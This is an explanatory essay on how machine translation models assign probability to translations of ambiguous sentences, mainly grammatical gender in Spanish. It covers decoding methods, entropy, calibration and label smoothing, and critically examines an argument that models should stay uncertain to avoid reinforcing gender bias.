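# Should Translation Models Stay Uncertain When the Source Is Ambiguous?

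## Ambiguous sentences and the probabilities a translation model assigns

Current machine translation systems are neural networks that learn from large collections of text to translate from one language into another. For any sentence they receive (the source), they can assign a probability to every possible translation. When the source has one clear meaning, they should give most of the probability to translations that express it. How they should divide the probability is less clear when the source has several possible meanings and nothing in the text decides between them. The system still has to output something, and the language it translates into (the target) may have no equally vague wording.

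Human translators also face this difficulty. In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the linguist Roman Jakobson argued that speakers can convey nearly anything in any language, but that languages differ in "what they must convey". To translate his example, "I hired a worker", into Russian, a translator must know whether the hiring was completed and whether the worker was a man or a woman, because Russian grammar has no verb form or noun that leaves these open. Jakobson remarked that asking the English speaker about the worker's sex might seem irrelevant or indiscreet, yet the Russian translator has to answer that question.

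The same problem arises in machine translation with the sentence "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair." It comes from WinoMT, a collection of English test sentences about people in various occupations, which Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026) used to study several translation models in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. The collection also has versions of the sentence with "he" and "she". Spanish has "el mecánico" for a man and "la mecánica" for a woman, so "he" calls for the first and "she" for the second, while "they" is compatible with both. This assumes that the pronoun refers to the mechanic and not to "someone", which is the natural reading but not the only one. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also treat "they" as a pronoun for a person of any gender, and leave aside its use for non-binary people specifically.

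### How a model assigns probability

A model builds a translation from left to right out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the source and the tokens already in place. The probability of the whole translation is the product of these steps, as *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) sets out for language models in general:

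p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | y_<t, x)

Here x is the source, y is a translation, y_t is its token at position t, and y_<t is the sequence of tokens before it. The values of p(y | x) for all possible translations add up to one and form the model's predictive distribution.

Each token depends on the earlier ones, so a model usually fixes the mechanic's gender with the first token. Once the model has chosen "La", "mecánica" is almost certain to follow. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives "El" a probability of 0.55 and "La" 0.45, and that the matching noun always follows. Suppose also that the only other choice is between the verbs "llamó" and "telefoneó", which both mean "phoned".

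| Opening of the translation | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| El mecánico llamó | 0.55 × 0.5 | 0.275 |
| El mecánico telefoneó | 0.55 × 0.5 | 0.275 |
| La mecánica llamó | 0.45 × 0.9 | 0.405 |
| La mecánica telefoneó | 0.45 × 0.1 | 0.045 |

A user wants one translation, so the system needs a procedure for choosing a single text from the distribution. This is called decoding, and the result depends on the procedure the developer picks. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability; over many runs, 55% of the outputs would be masculine and 45% feminine. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. It starts with "El", and whichever verb it takes next, the resulting opening has a probability of 0.275. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial translations at each step. With k = 2 it keeps both "El" and "La", so it finds "La mecánica llamó"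 at 0.405. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) use a similar example to show how greedy search misses a more probable sentence.

Greedy decoding and beam search can therefore produce different genders from the same distribution. The most probable sentence in the table is feminine, although masculine is the more probable gender, because the masculine probability is split between two verbs. With real models and occupations, beam search more often favours the majority form.

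Beam search has long been the standard method in machine translation. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) gives widths of 3 to 5 as typical and treats greedy decoding as the special case with a width of 1. Large language models more often use sampling, but when *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) compared the two methods, beam search with a width of 5 consistently produced better translations but ran more slowly.

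Real models spread their probability over far more than four openings. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, drew 10,000 samples per sentence from an English-to-French model, and the samples covered only 24.9% of the total probability. The five candidates from a beam search of width 5 covered 14.6%. Newer models may spread their probability less widely, but nobody can list the whole distribution for any of them, so researchers study its shape through samples and the probabilities of particular tokens.

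### Entropy, and three reasons for a spread

Entropy, H = −∑ p ln p, is the usual measure of how widely probability is spread. The sum runs over all outcomes, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the only outcomes are a masculine and a feminine translation, entropy is highest when each has probability 0.5, at ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. It falls to 0.33 at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, to 0.06 at 0.99 and 0.01, and to zero when one outcome is certain. Entropy does not depend on which outcome is more likely, so a model that gives 0.9 to the masculine form has the same entropy as one that gives 0.9 to the feminine.

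A high value can have different causes. One is that a single meaning can be worded in many ways. Ott and colleagues point out that translations can be more or less literal, that a sentence can be active or passive, and that some languages let a writer drop small words such as "the" or "of". This paraphrase variation is harmless, since the user gets the same information either way. A second cause is that the source has several readings, or possible meanings. Ott and colleagues list missing gender, tense and number as typical cases when the target language is more inflected than the source.

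In the table above, the entropy over the four openings is 1.22 nats, of which 0.69 comes from the mechanic's gender and 0.53 from the choice of verb. The total alone does not show how much of the uncertainty is about meaning, which is why some measures compute entropy over meanings instead of wordings. The common term "intrinsic uncertainty" does not separate the two sources either. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) defines it as the existence of multiple viable outputs for one input, which includes both synonyms for "phoned" and a change in the mechanic's gender.

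The third cause is ignorance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English that has to handle a language it has seen little of. It may spread its probability over many translations of a clear sentence because it has not learned which one is right. Errors in the training data add to the spread. In two standard collections, Ott and colleagues found that between 1.1% and 2.0% of the supposed translations were largely copies of the source.

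### Ambiguities that force a choice

Most of the evidence on how translation models handle ambiguity concerns gender, partly because gender is easy to measure at scale. In Spanish, for example, a program can identify a noun's gender from its article or ending, and so can count large numbers of masculine and feminine outputs. Other ambiguities are harder to count, and models may handle them differently.

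English "you" doesn't specify number or formality. *Yall should read this!* (2019) notes that Spanish, Hebrew and French have different words for one addressee and for several. In an example from *Controlling Translation Formality Using Pre-trained Multilingual Language Models* (2022), "When were you born?" becomes the formal "¿Cuándo nació usted?" to a stranger and the informal "¿Cuándo naciste?" to a friend.

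Word sense is a more varied category. According to the textbook chapter *Translation Problems* (1994), French uses "patte" for an animal's leg, "jambe" for a human's and "pied" for a table's. Someone who speaks only English would hardly call "leg" ambiguous, or "mechanic" either. "Leg" is less specific than any of its French translations. This makes little difference for a translation model, since the target language requires a distinction that the source may not provide.

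In other cases the sentence's structure is ambiguous. "I saw her duck" may be about a bird or a movement, and the thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) uses this construction as an example of one that nobody can resolve without further context or knowledge of the world. The two meanings need different Spanish translations, "Vi su pato" and "La vi agacharse". But structural ambiguity does not always force a translator to choose one meaning. "The man saw the woman with the telescope", from *Trick or Neat* (2025), leaves open who has the telescope, and so does its word-for-word Spanish translation.

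Translators can sometimes avoid a choice that the grammar seems to demand. Jakobson considered "She has brothers", which is awkward to translate into a language that has one form for exactly two and another for more. The translator can pick one form, or can write "She has either two or more than two brothers" and let the reader decide. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used a second test set that includes a similar solution for gender, in which Italian translations avoid the masculine "gli oratori" ("the speakers") by writing the Italian for "the people who spoke before me". These solutions make the translation somewhat longer or less natural, and they don't work for every sentence.

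Ambiguities in a sentence also multiply. *Translation Problems* gives the example of a ten-word sentence with two meanings for each word and two possible structures, which makes 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible analyses. Readers notice very few of these, because grammar and common sense rule out the rest. "Cleaning fluids can be dangerous" could refer to the fluids or to the act of cleaning them, but "Cleaning fluids are dangerous" can refer only to the fluids. Only the few ambiguities that all such evidence leaves unresolved matter for the argument about uncertainty.

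### What could settle the matter

Whether an ambiguity can be resolved depends on the text the model is given. If the sentence before the mechanic's phone call was "She had been under the car all morning", the mechanic's gender may no longer be in doubt. A system that translates one sentence at a time cannot resolve the ambiguity because it does not use the earlier sentence.

*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) measured how much earlier sentences contribute. Its method compares the probability a model assigns to a word with and without the context C:

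P-CXMI = −ln [ p(y_t | y_<t, x) / p(y_t | y_<t, x, C) ]

If context raised the probability of "La" from 0.45 to 0.90, the score would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A word that gains nothing from context scores zero. The study scored words this way in TED talks translated from English into 14 languages, then looked for patterns among the highest-scoring words. One pattern was formality. In "Your daughter? Your niece?", a French translator who has written "Votre fille?", with the formal "your", should continue with "Votre nièce?". Other patterns involved pronouns, verb forms (English has one simple past, while the study counts six past forms in Spanish) and words that English leaves out because the previous sentence supplies them.

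An image can also resolve an ambiguity. In *VIDA*, Pan, Wang and Biemann (2026) assembled 2,500 English captions with Chinese translations, keeping only captions that two language models had both judged ambiguous without the picture. However, a model given the picture may not use it. Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model that accepts images, resolved every marked ambiguity in only 46.47% of the test cases. Because the model had the picture, these failures are due to the model and are weak evidence of how difficult the text is.

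The remaining option is to ask the user, which can resolve ambiguities that more text would not. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) notes that this adds a round of interaction. The user also may not know the answer if the sentence comes from someone else's letter.

When none of this is available, the ambiguity is "unresolvable", meaning that the text does not settle it, but some readings may still be more likely than others. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" The question could be about Canadian or Australian money, but the American reading is usually more probable.

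### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, and more training would not remove it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no further data would let a model predict heads with a probability better than 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and better training data can reduce it. Unresolvable ambiguity is aleatoric, since even a "perfect model", in the words of *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), could not resolve it.

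The comparison with a fair coin is slightly misleading, because one more sentence about the mechanic would remove the uncertainty, while no added information would help the model predict the coin. The definition of aleatoric uncertainty works if the input stays fixed. Further training does not reduce the uncertainty for this exact text, but adding text changes the amount of aleatoric uncertainty.

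The distinction matters in practice because, as Nahum and colleagues put it, ambiguity suggests asking for clarification or declining to answer, while missing knowledge suggests hedging, consulting a tool or improving the model. The division is rough, since paraphrase variation also counts as aleatoric but calls for no response. In *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023) propose replacing the two-way split with a two-dimensional classification of the sources of uncertainty, which they consider more informative.

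The probabilities alone do not show which kind of uncertainty is present. If a model splits its probability evenly between "El" and "La" for the "they" sentence, the split may reflect information that is missing from the source. The same split for the "she" sentence is a mistake, because the source specifies the gender. Low entropy does not show that the source was clear, either. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) discusses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film. A model with information about only one of the films will answer confidently even though the question is ambiguous. The paper is about question answering, but a translation model whose training data rarely used "mecánica" for a person would be in a similar position.

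A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match the actual frequencies. For example, it is calibrated on the sentences where it gives the feminine form a probability of 0.3 if the person is a woman in about 30% of them. A calibrated model need not be very informative. If 30% of the people in the whole collection were women, a model that gave the feminine form a probability of 0.3 in every sentence would also be calibrated, even if it did not use the pronouns.

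It is hard to say which frequency should count for an ambiguous sentence. Baan and colleagues describe two traditional interpretations of probability, as the frequency of an event over many repetitions and as an agent's degree of belief. The frequency interpretation needs something to repeat, which could mean giving the mechanic sentence to a hundred translators or collecting a hundred real situations in which someone might have written it. The two frequencies could easily differ, and a test set with one reference translation per sentence provides neither.

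## The argument for staying uncertain

The claim that a model should spread its probability over the readings of an ambiguous source comes from Staliūnaitė and colleagues, who argue for it in a few sentences at the start of their paper. The argument has four steps:

1. Context resolves much of the ambiguity in language, but not all of it.
2. Anyone who prefers one reading of an ambiguous sentence over another relies on biases.
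3. Language models reproduce existing social inequalities and also amplify them.
4. A well-designed model should therefore remain uncertain when its input is ambiguous, to avoid reinforcing biases.

They then set two conditions for an unbiased model. If the source makes a person's gender clear, the model should assign a higher probability to a translation with the correct gender than to one with the incorrect one. If the source leaves the gender open, the model should be more uncertain than it is for a clear source, whatever stereotypes the sentence evokes. In the mechanic example, "she" should make "la mecánica" more likely than "el mecánico", and "they" should produce a higher entropy than "he" or "she".

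These conditions are fairly easy to meet. Suppose a model gives the correct form a probability of 0.99 with "he" and with "she", and gives the masculine form 0.9 with "they". Its entropy over the two genders rises from 0.06 nats to 0.33, so it meets both conditions, even though greedy decoding would use the masculine form for every mechanic referred to as "they". The ideal model that Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe must also assign equal probabilities to "el" and "la" when the source mentions a protester of unknown gender. The four steps do not establish that an equal split is right, since a model that splits its probability 60/40 is uncertain too, so any particular split needs a separate argument.

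In an earlier version of the paper, the preprint *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) reached a different conclusion, that a well-designed model should ask for clarification or give several alternatives instead of making a single prediction. This is advice about what a system outputs, while the published version is about the probabilities behind the output. These can differ, since a model can be uncertain about every mechanic's gender and still write "el mecánico" every time.

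### Ambiguity that nothing resolves

Staliūnaitė and colleagues claim that some ambiguity has no resolution, citing Kees van Deemter's 1998 article *Ambiguity and Idiosyncratic Interpretation*, from a special issue of the Journal of Semantics on underspecification. The term comes from research on how computers should represent the meaning of sentences. A representation is underspecified if it does not contain enough information to determine exactly when the sentence is true, according to CSLI Publications' page for *Semantic Ambiguity and Underspecification*, an earlier collection that van Deemter edited with Stanley Peters.

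Ludlow (1997), in a review of *Semantic Ambiguity and Underspecification*, uses "John went to the bank" to explain the competing views. On the orthodox view, English has two words "bank", and the hearer has to work out which one the speaker used. Others hold that there is only one word, which leaves open whether the bank is a financial institution or the side of a river until the context settles it. The most radical view is that the question may never be settled, and that people communicate and reason with the sentence anyway. Ludlow names van Deemter among the contributors who pursue this view. Wurm (2025), in *The Family of Ambiguity Logics*, agrees that people sometimes understand a sentence without settling on one meaning.

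This research supports the claim that some ambiguity stays unresolved, but it is about logic and meaning, not probabilities. A formal representation can omit the mechanic's gender. A translation model choosing between "El" and "La" has to give each some probability, and even giving each 0.5 means treating them as equally likely. Spreading probability over the possible answers therefore goes further than leaving the question open.

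Researchers also need a way to tell which ambiguities are unresolvable. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes Claimify, a system that extracts factual claims from text. It treats an ambiguity as resolvable if readers who had the context would probably agree on the correct interpretation. Otherwise, it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.

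This standard has a weakness when readers share a gender stereotype. If they all picture mechanics as men, they would agree that the mechanic is a man, and the sentence would be classed as unambiguous only because of the stereotype. A safer test is whether a competent reader would reject either translation as wrong. Staliūnaitė and colleagues did something similar when they hired professional translators to mark masculine and feminine translations as correct or incorrect in context. For a sentence with "they", both translations count as correct.

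### Two meanings of "bias"

The claim that any preference between readings relies on bias is the most doubtful part of the argument, because "bias" has a broad and a narrow meaning. In psychology, bias can mean any leaning towards one reading. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a 1973 article by Helen Cairns here, which is about how people process sentences with ambiguous words. In discussions of fairness, bias means an unjust preference. Anyone who chooses a reading when the text does not settle which is right is biased in the broad sense, almost by definition, but only an unjust preference is a reason to worry about social inequality.

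An argument that shifts between two meanings of a word commits the fallacy of equivocation. In Ludlow's example, someone argues that universal happiness is the end of ethics, that everyone is happy, and that ethics is therefore over. The argument for uncertainty equivocates more subtly on the word "bias" if it treats every leaning as a prejudice. Staliūnaitė and colleagues were more careful in their preprint, where they acknowledged that linguistic biases make language easier to process and that only some of them do harm, but the published version leaves this out.

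Many preferences for one reading are reasonable even when they go beyond the text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ambiguity* (2011) discusses the sentence "I ordered filet mignon", which does not specify whether the meat should be cooked. A customer would complain if a waiter brought it raw, but not if a butcher did. If the target language had separate words for a cooked and a raw fillet, a translator would be right to use the setting to choose between them.

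Even the "clear" test sentences depend on a preference of this kind. In the mechanic sentence, readers take "she" to be the mechanic rather than "someone", partly because mechanics do repairs and partly because people tend to link the subject of one clause to the subject of the next. Staliūnaitė and colleagues list this second tendency among the biases in their data. A model without any such preferences would have no basis for favoring "la mecánica" as the correct translation, so it could not meet the condition for clear sentences.

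A model's preference can also come from the conventions of the target language. Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out that Russian speakers use the masculine "врач" ("doctor") even for a doctor they know to be a woman, because the feminine "врачиха" sounds rude. The Spanish word for "victim" is feminine whoever the victim is. A model can strongly prefer these forms without any assumption about the person affecting its choice.

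The preference for a masculine mechanic is harder to classify. If most mechanics are men, the occupation is evidence about a mechanic of unknown gender, much as the restaurant is evidence about the fillet. But if 60% of the mechanics in such sentences are men, this evidence justifies giving the masculine form a probability of 0.6, not 0.99. Background knowledge therefore affects how uncertain the model should be, but it doesn't refute the claim that the model should stay uncertain.

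This suggests a different argument for uncertainty, based on evidence instead of fairness, that a model should not be more confident than its information allows. That applies to "I saw her duck" as much as to the mechanic, whereas the fairness argument applies only where a preference disadvantages a group of people. The two arguments can also support different probabilities. If 95% of mechanics were men, the evidence would support a probability of 0.95 that the mechanic is a man, while someone concerned about stereotypes might still want an even split.

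The fairness argument also depends on the claim that models make existing inequalities worse. Staliūnaitė and colleagues support this claim with work on open-ended text generation and on how language models answer surveys, which is only indirect evidence about translation. But it is easy to see how translation could amplify inequalities. If 60% of the mechanics are men and the system always writes the more likely form, all of the mechanics in the translations are men. Finding out whether this strengthens readers' stereotypes would require studying the readers, not just counting grammatical forms.

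### What the writer meant

Writers usually have one meaning in mind, so it may seem odd to want a model to be uncertain about something that has a definite answer. Wurm defines an ambiguous phrase as one with at least two clearly distinct meanings, "only one of which is usually intended". Ludlow raises a similar point against the radical view. Someone can always ask a speaker which of two meanings they intended, and he says he doesn't know what an ambiguous thought would be. Even if a person says "I'm going to the bank" only to tell others that they are going out, and doesn't care which kind of bank the others imagine, the thought they want to convey is "I'm going out", which is not ambiguous.

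If Ludlow is right, there is a fact about what the writer meant, but the model does not have access to it. Similarly, someone who has not seen a face-down playing card should be unsure which card it is, even though it is a definite card. The existence of an answer is a good reason to ask the writer, if possible, but it does not justify confidence from a model that has only the text.

The writer may not have had a gender in mind for the mechanic. Like "leg", "mechanic" is less specific than its translations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such words general, not ambiguous, and gives the example of "aunt", which covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister. Someone who has dealt with the garage only by email may not know the mechanic's gender, but can still write a clear English sentence about the mechanic. The model is then uncertain about the mechanic's gender, not about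 what the writer meant, so asking the writer would not help.

Some writers leave out a person's gender on purpose, for example to protect the identity of someone who has made a complaint. Using either "el" or "la" in the Spanish translation would then add information the writer chose to withhold, however the model divides probability between them. A good translation would have to avoid specifying the gender, which translators can sometimes do.

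### Choosing a translation while uncertain

A translator can commit to a translation without being certain of it, which answers another objection, that translators have to commit themselves. A Spanish sentence about the mechanic needs an article, and "el or la, I'm not sure" is rarely acceptable, but a human translator can write "el mecánico" and still be unsure whether it is right. A translation model's predictive distribution can also stay uncertain when the model outputs one translation, because decoding doesn't change the distribution. Both of Staliūnaitė and colleagues' conditions are about the distribution, so a system that always outputs one confident-looking sentence can meet them.

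Most users see one translation and no probabilities. With greedy decoding, a model that gives the masculine form a probability of 0.51 looks the same to them as one that gives it 0.99, because both write "El mecánico". If the aim is to avoid reinforcing stereotypes, uncertainty that never affects the output does not help. The published argument is therefore incomplete without a premise about what the system does with its uncertainty.

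In the preprint, Staliūnaitė and colleagues supplied that premise by saying that the model should ask for clarification or give alternatives. In the published version, they mention a related use as future work, in which a system detects the ambiguity and includes both the masculine and feminine forms in the translation. The idea of asking the user to resolve an ambiguity is older than neural translation. In 1997, Ludlow imagined an intelligent database that detects an ambiguity it cannot resolve and asks its user for more information.

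Uncertainty can also matter when more text arrives. Suppose a later sentence mentions that the mechanic was late for netball practice, and that this is nine times as likely for a woman as for a man. By Bayes' rule, a translator who started with a 0.4 probability that the mechanic is a woman should raise it to about 0.86, since 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 and 3.6 / (3.6 + 0.6) ≈ 0.86. A translator who started at 0.01 should only reach about 0.08, and would still write "el mecánico". A translation model does not have to follow this calculation, because it learns from its training data how to respond to each combination of sentences. But the example shows why unjustified confidence can do damage later, even if it makes no difference to the first translation.

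### One thousand mechanics

Staying uncertain is also different from choosing at random. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system translates 1,000 messages that refer to a mechanic as "they". The mechanic is a man in 600 of them and a woman in 400, and nothing in the messages shows which. A model that has learned the overall proportions gives the masculine form a probability of 0.6 every time and is perfectly calibrated. The number of errors still depends on how the system chooses a form. If it always chooses the masculine, it makes 400 errors, but if it chooses at random according to the model's probabilities, it makes 480 on average.

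| How the system chooses | Errors about the 600 men | Errors about the 400 women | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Masculine 60% of the time, at random | 240 | 240 | 480 |
| Masculine 50% of the time, at random | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Always feminine | 600 | 0 | 600 |

If the system writes the masculine form with probability q, the expected number of errors is 600(1 − q) + 400q, or 600 − 200q. Always writing the masculine form (q = 1) gives the fewest errors, 400. Sampling in proportion to the system's probabilities gives an expected 480, so there is no reason to randomise if only accuracy matters.

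The rules also distribute errors differently. If the model always uses the masculine form, all 400 errors are about women, and the translations contain no female mechanics. Sampling at 60/40 gives 240 errors about each group, but because there are fewer women, a woman has a 60% chance of an incorrect form and a man has a 40% chance. Only sampling at 50/50 gives everyone the same chance, and it makes 500 errors.

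Sampling at 60/40 does get the overall proportions right. It produces 600 masculine translations on average, of which 360 are correct and 240 are not. Someone who read all 1,000 translations would get an accurate impression of how many mechanics are women, although nearly half of the sentences would be wrong. The correct proportions would matter to a researcher who studied the translations as a collection, or to a developer who used them to train another model, but they would do little for a mechanic who wants the message about their own work to be right.

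Giving some errors more weight never makes random choice better than both fixed rules. For example, an error about a woman might do more harm than an error about a man because it repeats a stereotype. If it counts c times as much, the total harm is 600(1 − q) + 400cq. The system then does least harm by always writing the masculine form if c is below 1.5, and by always writing the feminine form if c is above 1.5. At exactly 1.5, every rule does equally well. A defender of random choice therefore has to object to the pattern of errors itself, for instance because it is unfair for one group to bear all the errors, or because readers who never see "la mecánica" are worse off than readers who see it sometimes.

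Random choice can also make a translation inconsistent. If a message mentions the mechanic in three sentences, and the system translates each one separately and samples the gender at 60/40, all three will agree only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). In the other 72%, the mechanic will change gender partway through. Wurm uses "trust" for the assumption that an ambiguous term keeps the same sense throughout an argument, and people reading a letter assume much the same. The system could avoid the problem by choosing one gender for the whole message, but it would first have to recognise that the three sentences are about the same person.

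A calibrated model can instead use its uncertainty to decide when to give both forms. Suppose the system does this whenever the less likely form has a probability of at least 0.2. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it gives both forms for all 1,000 messages, so each user receives the correct form along with an incorrect one. If the model had given the masculine form a probability of 0.99, the system would have used only that form and made the same 400 errors about women as before.

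## What training and decoding do to the spread of probability

A rule such as "give both forms when the less likely one has a probability of at least 0.2" works only if the model's probabilities reflect how often each form is right. Ordinary training encourages this by rewarding probabilities that match the frequencies in the training data. Decoding hides most of the spread of probability from the user, and the further training that turns a language model into an assistant can shrink it.

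### Why ordinary training teaches a spread

Developers train a translation model on source sentences paired with human translations. For each token of the human translation, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and 3.00 nats when p is 0.05. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, called the cross-entropy.

Suppose the training data contain many sentences like the one that refers to the mechanic as "they". Translators used the masculine form in a fraction f of them, and nothing in the sources predicts which ones. If the model gives the masculine form a probability of q, that leaves 1 − q for the feminine form, because a standard model's probabilities add up to one (with sigmoid outputs, which score each token separately, they need not). The average loss is then

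L(q) = −f ln q − (1 − f) ln(1 − q)

and its slope is

L′(q) = −f/q + (1 − f)/(1 − q)

The slope is zero when f(1 − q) = (1 − f)q, which simplifies to q = f. The second derivative, f/q² + (1 − f)/(1 − q)², is always positive, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the frequency in the data. When 70% of the translations are masculine, the losses in nats are as follows.

| Probability of the masculine form | Loss if the translator wrote the masculine | Loss if the translator wrote the feminine | Average loss |
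|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

Raising the masculine probability from 0.70 to 0.95 lowers the loss by about 0.31 nats on each masculine translation but raises it by 1.79 on each feminine one, so the average loss rises when 30% are feminine. Matching the data's frequencies also minimizes the average loss when there are more than two options, because that loss always equals the entropy of those frequencies (0.61 nats here) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the model's probabilities match them.

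An even split also gives a higher loss than 0.70, so nothing in ordinary training favours the equal probabilities that Staliūnaitė and colleagues want for a protester of unknown gender. By default, the model is trained to match the corpus, the collection of texts used in training, including any skew. This may not be a good target, because the share of masculine forms in a corpus need not match the share of men in an occupation. Translators may write the masculine simply because they don't know the person's gender.

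*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) found that when translating from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, every system tested preferred masculine forms for gender-neutral occupations. The preference varied with the occupation, but the outputs reflected real differences between occupations only to a limited extent and exaggerated the masculine default. The study attributes this to masculine forms being more frequent in the training data and grammatically unmarked.

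The derivation above concerns a single token, but a reading can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain how training on tokens can still produce calibration over meanings. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its favoured answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. They then assume that training makes these adjustments when they are easy to learn, which requires that the model can predict, before writing anything, how its answers will divide among the meanings.

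Their tests support this account. Across four sets of maths and trivia questions, nearly all base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. They lost this calibration on maths problems when they reasoned step by step first, which is expected if a model cannot predict where its reasoning will lead. None of the tests involved translation, but the mechanic's gender should be easier than a maths problem because a Spanish translation usually reveals it in the first article.

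### Testing translation models against known frequencies

The most direct tests in translation date from 2018, before large language models dominated the field. Ott and colleagues used convolutional networks, an older design, trained on up to 35.5 million sentence pairs. In one experiment, they picked ten words in the target language that each occurred 3,000 to 7,000 times in the training data. They replaced every occurrence with one of two substitutes, chosen at random with set probabilities, and trained a new model on the altered text. Nothing in the source showed which substitute would appear, so the correct probabilities for the model to assign were the ones the researchers had set.

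In translations sampled from the new model, the substitutes appeared at close to the set rate, whatever the rate was. Beam search used a substitute too rarely if it had replaced less than half of the occurrences, and too often if it had replaced more than half. The model had therefore learned the proportions, and beam search distorted them. The experiment isolates the mechanism well, but real gender choices are more complicated because gender correlates with the occupation and with other words in the sentence.

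A sentence from the records of the European Parliament provided another check. "(The President cut off the speaker)" has 798 French translations in the training data, 36 of them distinct, which is enough to estimate how often translators choose each wording. The model's distribution closely matched the translators'. Few sentences recur this often, though, and the model had seen all of these translations in training. The match shows that the model can reproduce a spread it has seen many times, but it doesn't show whether the model can work one out for a new sentence.

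Ott and colleagues also tested calibration over sets of translations. For each source sentence, they took the 200 candidates from a beam search of width 200 and added up their probabilities. If the model is well calibrated and the sum is 0.3, the human translation should be among the 200 candidates about 30% of the time. They grouped the sentences by this sum and compared it with how often the human translation was actually among the candidates, and the two agreed closely.

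### Calibrated over sets, too spread out over sentences

The same models did much worse when Ott and colleagues compared individual translations using BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many words and short word sequences two texts share. Two human translations of the same English sentence into French had an expected score of 44.5, while two samples from the model had an expected score of only 28.6. For German, the figures were 32.1 and 24.2. The model's translations differed from one another more than human translations do.

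To see what the extra variety consisted of, they commissioned ten new translations of each of 500 sentences, each by a different translator, and matched every model output with the most similar human version. For English–French, 200 samples per sentence scored 39.1 on average against their closest match, compared with 56.4 for 200 beam search candidates, so the samples were on average less like anything the translators wrote. They did cover more of the human variety, since an average of 7.4 of the ten human translations were the closest match for at least one sample, compared with 5.0 for the beam.

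A model can be calibrated over sets and still have this fault. In an invented example, translators choose equally often among ten Spanish wordings of the mechanic sentence, six masculine and four feminine. A model spreads its probability evenly over 100 wordings, 60 masculine and 40 feminine, including the translators' ten.

| | Translators | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a masculine translation | 0.6 | 0.6 |
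| Probability of each of the ten wordings | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Chance that two translations are identical | 10% | 1% |
| Entropy over gender | 0.67 nats | 0.67 nats |
| Entropy over wordings | 2.30 nats | 4.61 nats |

The model assigns exactly the right total probability to the set of masculine translations, but gives each of the human wordings a tenth of the probability it should have. Ott and colleagues' test also averaged over groups of source sentences, so an overestimate for one sentence could offset an underestimate for another.

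An experiment with copies showed models spreading probability this way. The researchers trained models on data in which a known share of the "translations" were just copies of the source. When that share was low, the models' samples contained too few exact copies. When the researchers also counted partial copies, which had never appeared in the training data, the share matched that of the training data. The models had learned how common copying was but had moved some of its probability to partial copies.

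Ott and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they suspected that neural networks are too smooth to put probability on one sentence and none on its neighbours. Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) proposed a simpler explanation in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, a common training technique called label smoothing. It assigns the human translator's token, say, 90% of the target probability and spreads the other 10% across the whole vocabulary. By the derivation above, a model's best probability for a completely predictable token is then about 0.9 instead of 1. Even a sentence of 20 such tokens therefore gets a probability of only 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

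Roberts and colleagues trained models with and without label smoothing, and samples from the smoothed models resembled human translations less. Ott and colleagues did not report whether they used label smoothing, so it is only a plausible explanation for the excess spread in their models. If that explanation is correct, the excess spread has little to do with ambiguity. Smoothing would lower probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 for the mechanic's gender to 0.63 and 0.27, keeping their ratio the same, and give the remaining 0.1 to tokens that mostly make no sense there.

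Newer base models also spread their probability too widely, at least in long texts. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the entropy of models' own writing with their loss on human text, which should be equal. Entropy was higher, and the gap grew as the text got longer, because an odd token makes the next one harder to predict. On encyclopedia articles and stories, their fitted trend implies that making a model ten times as large shrinks the gap by only about 11%. They studied texts of up to 1,024 tokens and did not test translation. Errors have less room to build up in a one-sentence translation.

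### How decoding exaggerates the majority form

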